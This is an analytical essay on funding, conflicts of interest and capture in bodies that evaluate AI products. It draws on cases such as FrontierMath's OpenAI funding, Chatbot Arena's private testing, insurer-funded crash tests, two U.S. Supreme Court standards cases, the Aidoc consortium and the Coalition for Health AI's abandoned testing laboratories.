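FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI created to test AI models. After OpenAI's o3 model set a record on it, many of the mathematicians who had written its problems learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement.

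None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the problems whose solutions were withheld, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

Those 50 problems are a useful but small safeguard. If a model solves 12 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 37 percent, so only a large drop from its score on the other problems would be convincing. OpenAI was also to receive the text of the 50 problems, and a company can hire mathematicians to solve them.

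Epoch promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part. A pooled body that accepts a vendor's money could go further by keeping ownership of its test questions and refusing any contract that lets a funder decide when the body can disclose the funder's name.

### The leaderboard that lets companies test in private

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a score for each model, and AI companies often cite their rankings when they release a new model.

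*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions of their models on Chatbot Arena and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions there shortly before it released Llama 4.

A company that can discard low scores gains an advantage even if all its versions are equally good. The researchers submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary chance. That's true, but a company that keeps only its best score benefits from that chance. With a margin of about 21 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

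The size of the real advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues reported simulated gains of about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. It also said that any company could test privately, and that it had evaluated nine unreleased models for Cohere, an AI company that employed many of the paper's authors. Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, so both sides had something at stake. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address companies picking their best score.

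Companies also get data from the tests. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena's data, while 83 models with publicly available weights received about 30 percent between them. When the researchers trained a model on a mix containing 70 percent Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Arena objected that this test has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to its own leaderboard. The result still gives a pooled body another reason to keep its members' questions away from vendors.

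Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and limit how many versions a company could test privately, perhaps to three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, companies can still test several versions and receive the results privately, and the only stated limit is the capacity of Arena's system. If a score includes votes from before the model's release, Arena marks it as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This should remove most of the luck, but readers still can't see how many other versions the company tried.

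Arena introduced paid evaluations in September 2025, after this dispute, so the fees can't have caused it. The site probably already had a reason to accommodate the biggest companies, because it needed new models to attract visitors. Now it has a financial reason as well. Its evaluation business had annualized revenue of $100 million by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft (Roof and Drew, *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*).

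When LMArena announced its paid service in *New Product*, it promised to evaluate every released model by the same method regardless of commercial interests. There seems to be no public evidence that a customer has bought a better rank. But a buyer can't tell from the rankings alone whether LMArena has kept this promise, because a small favor to a customer would look the same as a slightly better model.

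### Crash tests that insurers pay for

American car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959 and still fund it. They pay out less when cars protect people better, so they have a reason to want crash tests that expose weak designs. The institute generally buys cars from dealers, which makes it hard for a manufacturer to supply a specially strengthened one.

In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front end hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. Only 3 of the first 11 models earned one of the top two ratings. Over the next four years, more than a dozen carmakers changed the structure of their vehicles, and most of the altered models earned the top rating.

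Some of them had strengthened only the side the institute tested. In 2016 it ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating for the driver's side, and only one would have earned the top rating there too. The institute began publishing passenger-side ratings the following year.

This lopsided result is strong evidence that the test caused the design changes, since a carmaker responding to general demand for safety would have little reason to protect only the driver. AI tests carry the same risk. If a pooled body checks whether software omits penicillin allergies from patients' notes, a vendor might fix that error but let the software keep omitting latex allergies.

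Malpractice insurers, or the risk pools through which many towns insure themselves, might fund AI tests for similar reasons. They would care about a missed case of sepsis that leads to a lawsuit, but perhaps not about false alarms that waste an hour of a nurse's time every night. Members might also report fewer problems if they thought the insurer would use the reports to raise their premiums. A report paid for by one insurer of 40 hospitals would also put much less money at risk than the institute's ratings, which can affect sales across the American car market.

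### Buyers have conflicts too

A vendor that fails a test could fairly object that its evaluators aren't neutral either. Mount Sinai supplied data for AI tests run by a company in which it had invested, and UPMC sells access to a testing platform it built. A hospital that sells its own sepsis model would benefit if a rival's model failed.

Even a hospital with nothing to sell may want a particular verdict. A hospital that has used a product for three years could face lawsuits and an expensive replacement after a bad report, while one negotiating a new contract could use the same report to get a discount. Suppose 30 of a pooled body's 40 members already use the product under test. If members vote on whether to publish, those who would be embarrassed by a failure have a large majority.

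Research on credit ratings supports this objection. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that ratings paid for by investors can lean toward the client's position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinize the rating. A pooled body could invite similar scrutiny by publishing its methods and letting the vendor and outside researchers respond.

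Member funding still has an advantage over vendor funding. Every vendor wants its own product to pass, while members may want different things, and no single member pays much of the cost. If three hospitals each paying $5,000 a year quit over a harsh report, the body loses $15,000. The laboratory in the earlier example would lose $50,000 in expected income by failing one vendor. This advantage mostly disappears if one large hospital system pays half the dues, or if nearly all the members depend on the same vendor.

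The body can also keep members with a stake in the result away from the decision. Each member would declare its investments, its own AI products and whether it already uses the product under test. Members with investments or rival products would not choose the test or edit the report. Excluding every member that uses the product would go too far, because these members know it best and may have the only data. The body would do better to agree on the passing score before the test and let staff publish the result without a vote.

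### Rules for funding an evaluator

Four rules have some evidence behind them, though none of it comes from a pooled body for AI.

- **Take the choice of tester away from the vendor.** The pooled body should assign the tester, pay a fixed fee that covers the real cost and have someone else repeat a random share of the work. Duflo and colleagues tested these changes together, so a body that adopts only one of them can't count on the same result.
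- **Register every test and publish every result.** Oostrom's findings support this most directly, and Arena's private tests show why it matters for AI as well.
- **Keep funders out of the design, analysis and reporting.** The evidence here is weaker, since it rests largely on one comparison within the review by Nejstgaard and colleagues.
- **Keep some test cases secret and change them regularly.** The passenger-side crash results show what manufacturers may do when they know exactly what a tester will check.

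Other sensible rules are supported mainly by argument rather than evidence. A body could refuse to take more than, say, 10 percent of its budget from any one funder, but no study shows that 10 percent is safer than 20. It could keep a year's expenses in reserve, so that staff can publish a report even if it makes several members quit. It could also exclude members with a financial stake.

Disclosing who pays is easy and worth doing, but there is little reason to think it would be enough. In Gujarat, everyone involved knew that the plants paid their auditors. The regulator, the auditors and the plants even agreed that the reports were unreliable, but the plants kept buying them.

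The hardest case is a levy on vendors. Members could require every company that bids for their business to pay $5,000 into a testing fund, whether or not the body tests its product. Forty bidders would cover a $200,000 test, and none would have a say over who does the testing. The levy would remove the reward for pleasing any one vendor, but the body would still depend on vendors as a group and might hesitate to set a standard that drove most of them away.

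## How an evaluation body is captured and how to tell

Vendors can gain influence over an evaluation body without paying it anything. They can fill its meetings with friendly voters, for example, or become the only people who understand its tests. If the body's decisions keep shifting in the vendors' favor as a result, the vendors have captured it.

The economist George Stigler made the idea of capture famous in 1971, when he argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation and gains the most from it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the essay never used the phrase "regulatory capture." Later writers often looked at who gained from a rule and concluded that the winners must have arranged it.

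Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that such stories make capture plausible without proving it. Under their stricter definition, quoted in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation is captured only if it consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and does so because of "the intent and action of the industry itself."

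The Federal Radio Commission's 1927 refusal to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting shows why the extra conditions matter. The decision protected existing stations from new rivals, and people later treated it as a classic example of capture. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, describe a reexamination that found essentially no evidence of improper influence by broadcasters. Listeners and manufacturers had also supported the decision.

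The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket comparing an agency's decisions with the purpose of the laws it carries out. A pooled evaluation body has no such law, but it can have a charter. If the charter commits the body to finding out whether products work in small hospitals and telling members the results, critics can check whether it does that. They would have almost nothing to check if the charter only committed it to "advance responsible AI".

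Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose a pooled body is worth $300,000 a year to its members and costs them $100,000. If vendors' influence makes it $50,000 less useful, members still come out $150,000 ahead. Moss and Carpenter call this weak capture. If the body steers members toward bad products and the damage reaches $250,000, members would be $50,000 better off without it, which is strong capture. Moss and Carpenter suspect strong capture is rare among regulators.

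### How outsiders gain control

The best-documented cases involve packed votes and captured committees, and two are described below. Other routes to capture are harder to spot because they look like ordinary work.

A body that tests AI may depend on the vendor for the running product, the update history and explanations of odd results. After a year of meetings with the vendor's engineers, an evaluator might sincerely come to agree that a missing allergy is a minor "edge case." Moss and Carpenter call this cultural capture. But they also discuss Nolan McCarty's work, which shows that regulators of complex products may have to rely on industry for information, and that the results can favor industry even when the regulators are doing their best for the public. Reliance on vendors is therefore a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove capture.

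Staff also move between buyers and vendors. Lawrence Tanenbaum, who had advised Subtle Medical since 2019, became its executive medical director after helping the imaging company RadNet evaluate and deploy the vendor's MRI software (AuntMinnie's *Subtle Medical names Tanenbaum executive medical director*). The diagnostic AI company Aidoc hired the former chief information officer of a 16-hospital system (Becker's Hospital Review's *Health system CIO joins AI startup*) and a former president of the American Medical Association (Axios (2026)). None of these moves shows that anyone judged a product dishonestly, but an evaluator who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the vendor.

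Expensive standards can favor large vendors even if the standards are sensible. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the example of drug approval, whose costs established firms can bear much more easily than small innovators. If a pooled body requires a $200,000 test, the test costs 2 percent of a year's earnings for a vendor earning $10 million a year from its product, but two-thirds for a start-up earning $300,000.

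Large vendors may then defend the test because it keeps rivals out. The economist Kip Viscusi gave this explanation for why big textile firms stopped asking for changes to a cotton dust rule once they had complied with it. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support could also explain why the rule survived. To show capture, a critic of the $200,000 test would need evidence that large vendors had pushed for the expensive version and that a cheaper one would have protected patients just as well.

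### Capture by members and governments

A pooled body's largest members can also get it to favor their own needs. Suppose one health system pays half the dues and supplies most of the data. The body might test an imaging tool for big teaching hospitals and never test the scoring model that a 25-bed hospital uses. The small hospital would then be paying for work that serves other members, even though nobody had corrupted the tests. Removing vendors from the board would not prevent this.

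A state that funds the body has its own interests. It may have just bought the chatbot under test, or may want to attract AI companies. Elected officials can put the same pressure on regulators. Moss and Carpenter cite a study of the Minerals Management Service, the agency widely accused of capture after the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Oil companies did influence the agency, but so did voters and legislators, who had given it aims that may have been incompatible. If a pooled body is lenient toward a product that a state favors, its members should find out who asked for the leniency before they blame the vendor.

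### The steel companies that packed a meeting

The National Electrical Code is a set of wiring rules that many American states and cities adopt as law. A private group, the National Fire Protection Association, revises it every three years. Around 1980 the code let builders run wires through steel tubing, called conduit, and a company named Carlon wanted it to allow plastic tubing too. The dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Indian Head was Carlon's parent company.

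A technical panel approved the plastic tubing in December 1979, but a majority at the association's annual meeting still had to agree. Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to sign up new members who would vote no. The *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* reports that Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people. Allied's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that these recruits included sales agents and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies together had 230 votes, and they won by 394 to 390. Without the 155 recruits, they would have lost by 390 to 239.

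Carlon appealed within the association and lost, then sued. The jury found that Allied had followed the association's rules but had subverted its process, and awarded $3.8 million, which antitrust law triples. Allied argued that it was lobbying, because so many governments adopt the code, and that antitrust law doesn't cover lobbying. The Supreme Court disagreed, seven to two. It said that a private association whose members have money at stake is not a legislature, and that Allied could not defend itself just by showing it had obeyed rules that lacked safeguards against biased members.

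Votes were cheap, and the people casting them didn't need to know anything about wiring. A pooled body could have the same weakness. If dues are $5,000 and 25 members come to the annual meeting, a vendor could outvote them by paying $130,000 for 26 friendly clinics to join.

A one-year waiting period would have stopped Allied from recruiting voters after the panel's decision, since the meeting came only five months later. But Carlon had made its proposal in 1978, so a rival could have recruited voters earlier. A stronger rule would have given each company one vote, counting its employees and sales agents as part of the company. The association could also have limited the meeting to sending a proposal back to the technical panel with reasons.

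The steel companies may have been partly right about safety. The association still had doubts about how the plastic behaved in a fire, and when it approved the tubing in 1984, it limited its use to buildings of up to three stories. Allied would have been free to present accurate evidence of the danger and try to persuade the other members.

### The letter that ruined a competitor

The U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982) involved a company that harmed a rival without a vote. The engineers' society publishes a boiler safety code that 46 states had adopted. The code required a device that shuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because the boiler could otherwise explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In 1971 a newer company, Hydrolevel, won over an important McDonnell &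 Miller customer with a version that waited briefly before shutting off the fuel, so that bubbles and surges didn't trigger it.

Hoke (2011), in *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior*, tells what happened next:

1. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and colleagues met its chairman, T. R. Hardin, an executive at an insurer whose owner soon afterward bought McDonnell & Miller.
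2. James and Hardin helped draft a letter asking the society whether a device with a time delay met the code. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it.
3. The society's boiler committee, unaware of who had written the question, passed it to Hardin to answer.
4. Hardin wrote that such devices gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level. The rules let him reply without consulting his subcommittee if he called the reply unofficial.
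5. A staff member signed the reply on the society's letterhead, and McDonnell & Miller showed it to customers as a sign that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

Months later Hydrolevel learned of the letter and demanded a correction. The society explained that a delay was acceptable if the fuel still stopped in time, but many customers remained wary. Hydrolevel sued after James revealed his role to a Senate hearing, and went bankrupt before the trial. McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and the insurer for $75,000. The society refused to settle, arguing that it wasn't responsible for what volunteers did without its permission, and ended up with a $4.5 million judgment against it.

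The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that the society had lent these men its reputation and was in the best position to prevent them from abusing it. If the society were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have a reason to supervise its volunteers as little as possible.

The society erred by letting one person speak in its name about a product without asking whether he had a stake in the answer. A disclosure rule might have helped, but Hardin could have lied. A better rule would have required two disinterested people to review any statement about a product, and the society to send it to every affected manufacturer before releasing it to anyone else. Hydrolevel would have spotted the problem within days. A pooled body needs this rule for emails as well as formal reports, because a vendor's salespeople can forward a staff member's casual reply to forty hospitals.

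Both cases show intent and action by a competitor, so they meet the hardest part of Carpenter and Moss's test, but neither shows repeated decisions against the public interest. One bad vote and one bad letter are strong evidence of manipulation but don't establish that an industry had captured either organization.

### The Diagnostic AI Consortium

A current case is much harder to judge. On 11 August 2026, twelve large American health systems formed the Diagnostic AI Consortium with Aidoc, whose software flags urgent findings in medical scans. The members care for nearly 20 million patients a year, according to Aidoc (2026). They promise to design ways of working with diagnostic AI, measure the effects on safety, quality and speed, and turn what works into practices that any health system can adopt. They expect to share first results in 2027.

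The members have a good reason to cooperate. In University Hospitals' *Twelve U.S. Health Systems and Aidoc Unite to Confront America’s Diagnostic Capacity Crisis*, a doctor from the hospital system argues that no single center sees enough variety in scans and diseases to build models that work safely elsewhere.

But Aidoc is at the center of the work. On its consortium page, Aidoc calls itself the "technology partner and convener." Its aiOS platform will handle deployment and monitoring at the members' sites. Aidoc will also supply investigational products, including one that drafts radiology reports. Medical Laboratory Observer's *Healthcare Innovation feature shines light on the urgency of building a diagnostic AI consortium* reports that the design work is meant to support market authorizations from the Food and Drug Administration. Aidoc could therefore use the members' work to help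 bring its next products to market.

At least four of the twelve were already customers. Mercy began rolling out Aidoc's software in January 2025 (Mercy 2026). University Hospitals had installed the platform in 13 hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Clinical AI platform Aidoc now deployed...*, and Advocate Health had announced its own wide deployment. Sutter Health had tested Aidoc on more than 10,000 of its patients' cases before going live and found that the results closely matched its radiologists' readings, according to its *AI Support at Scale Sets One Health System Apart*. So at least one member can check the product for itself, and the members may speak well of Aidoc because it works.

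The consortium fits the broad definition of a pooled evaluation body if its members share their test results. But it doesn't help a small buyer with its most important decision, whether to buy Aidoc's product, a rival's or neither. ICT&health's *Twelve US health systems join forces to test diagnostic AI at scale* (2026) points out that the consortium is not a vendor-neutral evaluation of competing systems. It is closer to a research partnership between Aidoc and some of its largest customers, and none of the founding members is a small independent hospital.

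There is no evidence so far that Aidoc has captured the consortium. Aidoc's role has been public from the start, and the consortium has published no results that could have shifted in Aidoc's favor. Aidoc does have a conflict of interest, and its announcement omits who pays for the work, who votes and who decides what to publish. The table lists evidence that would help tell cooperation from capture.

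| What to check | Ordinary cooperation | Sign of capture |
|---|---|---|
| Results from 2027 onward | Members publish tests in which Aidoc did badly | Bad results repeatedly disappear after Aidoc sees them |
| Recommended practices | Hospitals can follow them with any vendor's software | They keep requiring features that only aiOS has, for no clinical reason |
| Rival products | Members test them and publish the results | Aidoc persuades members to drop or delay such tests |
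| Reports before publication | Aidoc corrects facts, and members record the changes | Aidoc repeatedly gets members to soften accurate findings |

Comparing the consortium's figures with those from outside tests would help too. If errors were equally likely in either direction, the consortium's figures would be more favorable in at least nine of ten comparisons only about 1 percent of the time. Even a result that lopsided might mean only that the members have better scanners. Showing that Aidoc was responsible would require drafts, minutes or emails.

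A favorable report alone would show very little. Two weeks after the launch, Mercy (2026) publicized a white paper with Aidoc that described faster diagnoses. In one case it described, the software flagged a potentially deadly blood clot on a scan done for another reason. The patient benefited, but one case can't show how many clots the software misses.

### Safeguards and what they cost

The most obvious protection is to let only buyers vote. That would have kept the steel companies from voting on a rival's product, but someone has to decide who counts as a buyer. A hospital system that sells its own AI is also a vendor, so it should lose its vote on competing products. New members should wait a year before voting, which is hard on a town that joined because of an urgent problem.

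A fair objection to such a rule is that vendors know things nobody else does. Hoke, former general counsel of the civil engineers' society, defends committees that include interested experts, as long as the experts balance one another and disclose their interests. A pooled body that shut vendors out would probably make more mistakes, such as testing a product with the wrong settings. But vendors could answer questions in writing, correct facts in a draft and leave before the vote. Moss and Carpenter also list independent experts and official "devil's advocates," who are assigned to argue against the prevailing view. Paying one for 20 hours at $150 an hour would add $3,000 to each test.

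A duty to publish every result by a fixed date makes it harder for anyone to hide a failure, but it also makes legal trouble more likely. If a lawyer spends 20 hours on each report at $300 an hour, ten reports cost $60,000, or $1,500 for each of 40 members. Some vendors will also refuse to cooperate if they can't block an unfavorable report, so the body will have to test their products through members who already use them.

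Outside laboratories should repeat some of the tests, as in the Gujarat experiment. Two repeats a year, at the $1,000 per member estimated earlier, would produce only ten comparisons in five years, so this safeguard is better at discouraging dishonest tests than at proving a long-term bias.

Term limits would prevent someone like Hardin from controlling a committee for decades, but they would also use up the supply of experts. If only 12 people across the membership can lead a test, a committee of six whose members serve a single three-year term will have used all of them within six years. It might be enough to rotate the chair and bar evaluators from working for a vendor for a year after judging its product. The body may have to pay evaluators more to accept that restriction.

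Vendors need a way to appeal because evaluators make mistakes and because a competitor may have influenced a bad verdict. Carlon's failed appeals suggest that the panel must be able to examine how a decision was made and overturn it. Appeals also cause delay. If a product changes every six months, a 30-day appeal takes up about a sixth of the time the verdict is current. The body can allow one appeal per report and warn members about serious dangers while the appeal is pending.

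Small members need reserved seats, perhaps three out of nine, and a say in which products the body tests. A part-time mayor can't attend meetings for free, so the body might pay each of the three representatives $5,000 a year, or $375 for each of 40 members. The greater risk is that a large health system leaves and takes its data with it because its share of the costs is larger than its share of the votes.

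These safeguards won't stop people from accusing the body of capture. A vendor whose product fails can always claim that rivals rigged the test, which is much easier than fixing the product. Moss and Carpenter think that companies today more often try to weaken or remove regulation, which they call corrosive capture, than to use it against competitors. Carpenter and Moss add that people who casually allege capture often demand that the government abolish an agency instead of reforming it. Critics of the Coalition for Health AI made similar charges, and some of the companies that would have faced its tests stood to gain from having no tests.

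Members should therefore ask anyone who claims the body has been captured which decisions changed, who changed them and what the body should have decided instead. If the evidence is sound, they can replace a committee or repeat a test. Closing the body makes sense only if its advice has become worse than no advice, because a hospital that loses it will usually go back to relying on the vendor's brochure.

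## The Coalition for Health AI and its abandoned testing laboratories

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group of hospitals, universities and technology companies, made the most ambitious attempt so far at a pooled evaluation body for AI. It relaunched as a nonprofit in March 2024 with a plan for a national network of testing laboratories. Senior federal officials supported the plan, but about a year later CHAI had given it up. Its members included vendors as well as buyers, and some of its troubles came from that mixture rather than from pooling.

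### The plan for 30 laboratories

Shah, Halamka, Saria and colleagues proposed a national network of laboratories for evaluating health AI in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), which the journal JAMA published online in December 2023. They argued that health care had guidance on how to evaluate AI but no national, publicly available way to do it. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, they suggested starting with a few laboratories that would try different approaches.

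In March 2024, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said he expected about 30 testing laboratories to open that year. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs* reports that he compared the network to Consumer Reports and promised public report cards on the models it tested. He also wanted to help hospitals with little money validate products on their own patients.

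That combination would have suited a 25-bed hospital well, because it could have read a report card for free and then run the local part of the test with CHAI's tools. In Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, John Halamka, who chaired CHAI's board, and Paul Cerrato warned that a national network would approve unsuitable algorithms if it ignored local conditions. But they also wrote that smaller hospital systems would be at a distinct disadvantage if every provider had to build its own laboratory.

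By October 2024 no laboratory had opened. About 80 people from member organizations met in Las Vegas that month to discuss the plan, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*. They were still asking who the main customers would be, who would pay, how the laboratories would disclose conflicts of interest and how poorly resourced providers would get the findings. Meanwhile, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

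The other questions depended heavily on who the customer was, because a developer that pays for a test will probably insist on deciding whether to publish the result. CHAI promised public report cards before it settled this, and by May 2025, when it certified the BeeKeeperAI arrangement, it let the vendor decide whether to publish.

### Who paid and who voted

Founding health systems, including Duke, Mayo Clinic, Stanford and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million, according to an agreement that Fierce Healthcare obtained. The article doesn't specify whether each system pledged that amount or all of them pledged it together. At the $200,000 per test assumed earlier for shared work, a joint pledge would pay for about six tests, while separate pledges from the four named systems would pay for 25.

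According to CHAI, its founding partners from industry were Amazon, CVS Health, Google and Microsoft. One startup told Fierce Healthcare that it and some others had agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, but the terms are not public. Such an arrangement gives CHAI a reason to speak well of those companies, because it earns more when they sell more.

Two federal officials sat on CHAI's nine-member board but could not vote. Micky Tripathi was the national coordinator for health IT, and Troy Tazbaz ran the FDA's digital health center. Both left the board in July 2024. Tripathi told Fierce Healthcare that his new job, which covered the whole health department, could create conflicts. The FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level.

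Michael Pencina, a CHAI co-founder, pointed out that large technology companies had only one of the board's seven votes. His point is a fair answer to the charge that Google and Microsoft ran CHAI, but it leaves out the universities and hospitals that also develop AI. The founding partners, including the technology companies, also had guaranteed seats on an advisory board, according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*.

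### What the critics objected to

Startups and their investors began objecting almost as soon as CHAI announced the laboratories, which Halamka expected major universities to host. Julie Yoo of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Politico (Reader, 2024) that several of the prospective reviewers ran their own AI incubators and could end up judging their competitors. Yoo also had an interest, because her firm invests in companies that might have faced the tests, but the conflict she described was real.

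Axios reported in November 2024 that Anderson said the laboratories should not have "commercial entanglements" with a vendor whose model they were validating. This rule would stop a university from testing the models of a company it had invested in. The university could still test a product that competed with its own, unless CHAI also counted rivalry as an entanglement.

Other critics worried about cost. Punit Soni, who runs the startup Suki AI, said that a high barrier to entry would make it hard for smaller companies to compete. Anderson told Reader that small firms should join CHAI if they wanted a say, and Halamka promised dues on a sliding scale. Shamim Nemati, a medical researcher in San Diego, wanted government-regulated clinical trials at many sites instead. Anderson replied that tests on past patients' records would be cheaper. That is true, but such tests can't show whether doctors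 respond to an alarm.

Republican politicians took up the startups' case. At a hearing in May 2024, Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks said that the proposed laboratories didn't pass "the smell test." The next month, Republican lawmakers complained to the FDA that CHAI's governance guaranteed no place for small businesses. Grogan and Lopez (2024), two health policy advocates, asked the Justice Department's antitrust division to scrutinize the laboratories. Joe Grogan had been President Trump's domestic policy director. Miller-Meeks and three other House Republicans asked Tripathi, while he was still at the health department, to withdraw support for the laboratories (Fox, *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*).

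The harshest attack came in October 2025 from Jim O'Neill, the deputy health secretary, and Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner. In the Washington Examiner article *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*, they accused the Biden administration of giving CHAI the power to regulate and stifle startups. They called CHAI "a virtual and unethical syndicate" and refused to make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. shared the article and called CHAI a cartel.

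CHAI had no regulatory power, and it described the laboratories as outside any government regulatory process. But O'Neill and Makary had some grounds for suspicion. In September 2024, a senior Biden official announced that the administration would launch a national network of assurance laboratories. Anderson said at the time that he didn't know what the announcement meant. The health department's AI strategy, published days before Trump took office, cited the JAMA article and raised the possibility of new rules to support national testing. A startup could reasonably have concluded that voluntary testing might become mandatory.

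Anderson told Gizmodo that CHAI had nothing to do with government regulation. He said that 700 of its 3,000 members were startups, and that they outnumbered the big technology companies in its working groups, where each company had one seat. That suggests startups had a voice, but not that they had equal influence over CHAI's leaders. The charge of capture is harder to support because the laboratories never produced verdicts that anyone could show favored industry. The critics had identified conflicts of interest in the design, which CHAI might have fixed.

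After the attack, CHAI lost Microsoft and Amazon as members, and Microsoft's chief scientific officer left CHAI's board. When *Breaking News* (2025), a post on a health care blog, was published, Amazon had let its membership lapse and Microsoft was still reviewing its own. The post reported that neither company had linked its decision to the administration. Anderson said that no hospitals or other care providers left, and that several joined.

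### Why CHAI gave up the laboratories

Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the laboratories collapsed near the beginning of Trump's second term, after a series of events rather than one decision. He recalled a conversation in early 2025 with one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of AI models and could not afford to do the same for many more. After similar conversations with other providers, CHAI decided to help hospitals manage the AI they already used.

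CHAI announced nothing about the change until June 2025, when Anderson told members that the laboratories were "not dead" and described the change as a renaming. He now says that CHAI wrongly assumed doctors and nurses would care most about testing before purchase, when they cared more about monitoring afterward.

Weak demand is a plausible reason CHAI abandoned the laboratories. Many hospitals with predictive models were doing little testing of their own, and nobody had lined up a model for the BeeKeeperAI arrangement when CHAI announced it. Hospitals' interest in monitoring doesn't fully explain the decision, because CHAI had also planned for the laboratories to evaluate models after deployment and could have started with that work.

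A very well-resourced hospital is also a poor guide to what a small one needs. It may have data scientists who can test a product before purchase, so its main problem becomes monitoring dozens of products. A 25-bed hospital may need help with both testing and monitoring. If "millions" means $2 million and "a handful" means five models, the large hospital spends $400,000 a year on each. At that rate, nine models would cost a small hospital $3.6 million a year, or 12 percent of its revenue if it takes in $30 million. A smaller hospital might not need all of this spending, but the example supports the premise that small deployers can't do all this work alone.

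The lack of a payer probably mattered at least as much as weak demand. If each of 30 laboratories had a few staff and cost $600,000 a year, the network would cost $18 million a year and need 900 paid tests a year, at $20,000 each, to break even. CHAI had no obvious source for that many. Hospitals could read public report cards without paying for them, and a developer already selling its product had little reason to risk a bad result.

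If a few hundred hospitals had promised to buy heart failure software only from companies that took CHAI's test, developers that didn't take it would have lost sales. CHAI had many members, but they hadn't made this promise. Its tests were voluntary, though a hospital could ask a developer to take one before a purchase. CHAI's experience therefore can't show whether organized buyers could have made vendors cooperate.

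A third difficulty was protecting vendors' intellectual property, particularly if universities with their own AI projects were to handle startups' models. By May 2025, CHAI could use BeeKeeperAI's secure software for this, but no customers were waiting even then, which suggests that protecting it wasn't the main obstacle. However, CHAI had changed course before it had this solution, so worries about intellectual property could still have slowed the plan in 2024.

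CHAI made its decision early in 2025, so the attack that October can't have caused it. Politics could still have contributed, because Republicans had opposed the laboratories since mid-2024 and Trump's victory that November made federal support unlikely. A federal rule might have forced developers to pay for tests, so the election may have removed the laboratories' best hope of finding customers. Anderson disputes that relations with the new administration were bad then. He said CHAI met Trump's transition team days after the election and had good conversations over the following months, and that O'Neill's attack surprised him.

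CHAI most likely abandoned the laboratories because it had no committed customers and lost its best chance of getting the government to create some. Much of the evidence comes from Anderson, who has an interest in presenting the change as a response to members' needs. Fierce Healthcare's account also relies partly on an anonymous executive, and its reporter took a job at a health AI company while working on the story, though that company wasn't a source.

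### What CHAI did instead

In June 2025 CHAI announced four more partner companies, including Signal1, whose software helps hospitals track their AI tools. CHAI called them "assurance resource providers," the same label it gave BeeKeeperAI, although tracking a hospital's tools differs from independently testing a vendor's product. The companies agree to CHAI's standards and build its materials into their software.

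By February 2026 CHAI was changing the label again, and it told the companies to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified. They now belong to a broader partner program. If any partners also share revenue with CHAI, a hospital has reason to treat CHAI's recommendation of them with some caution.

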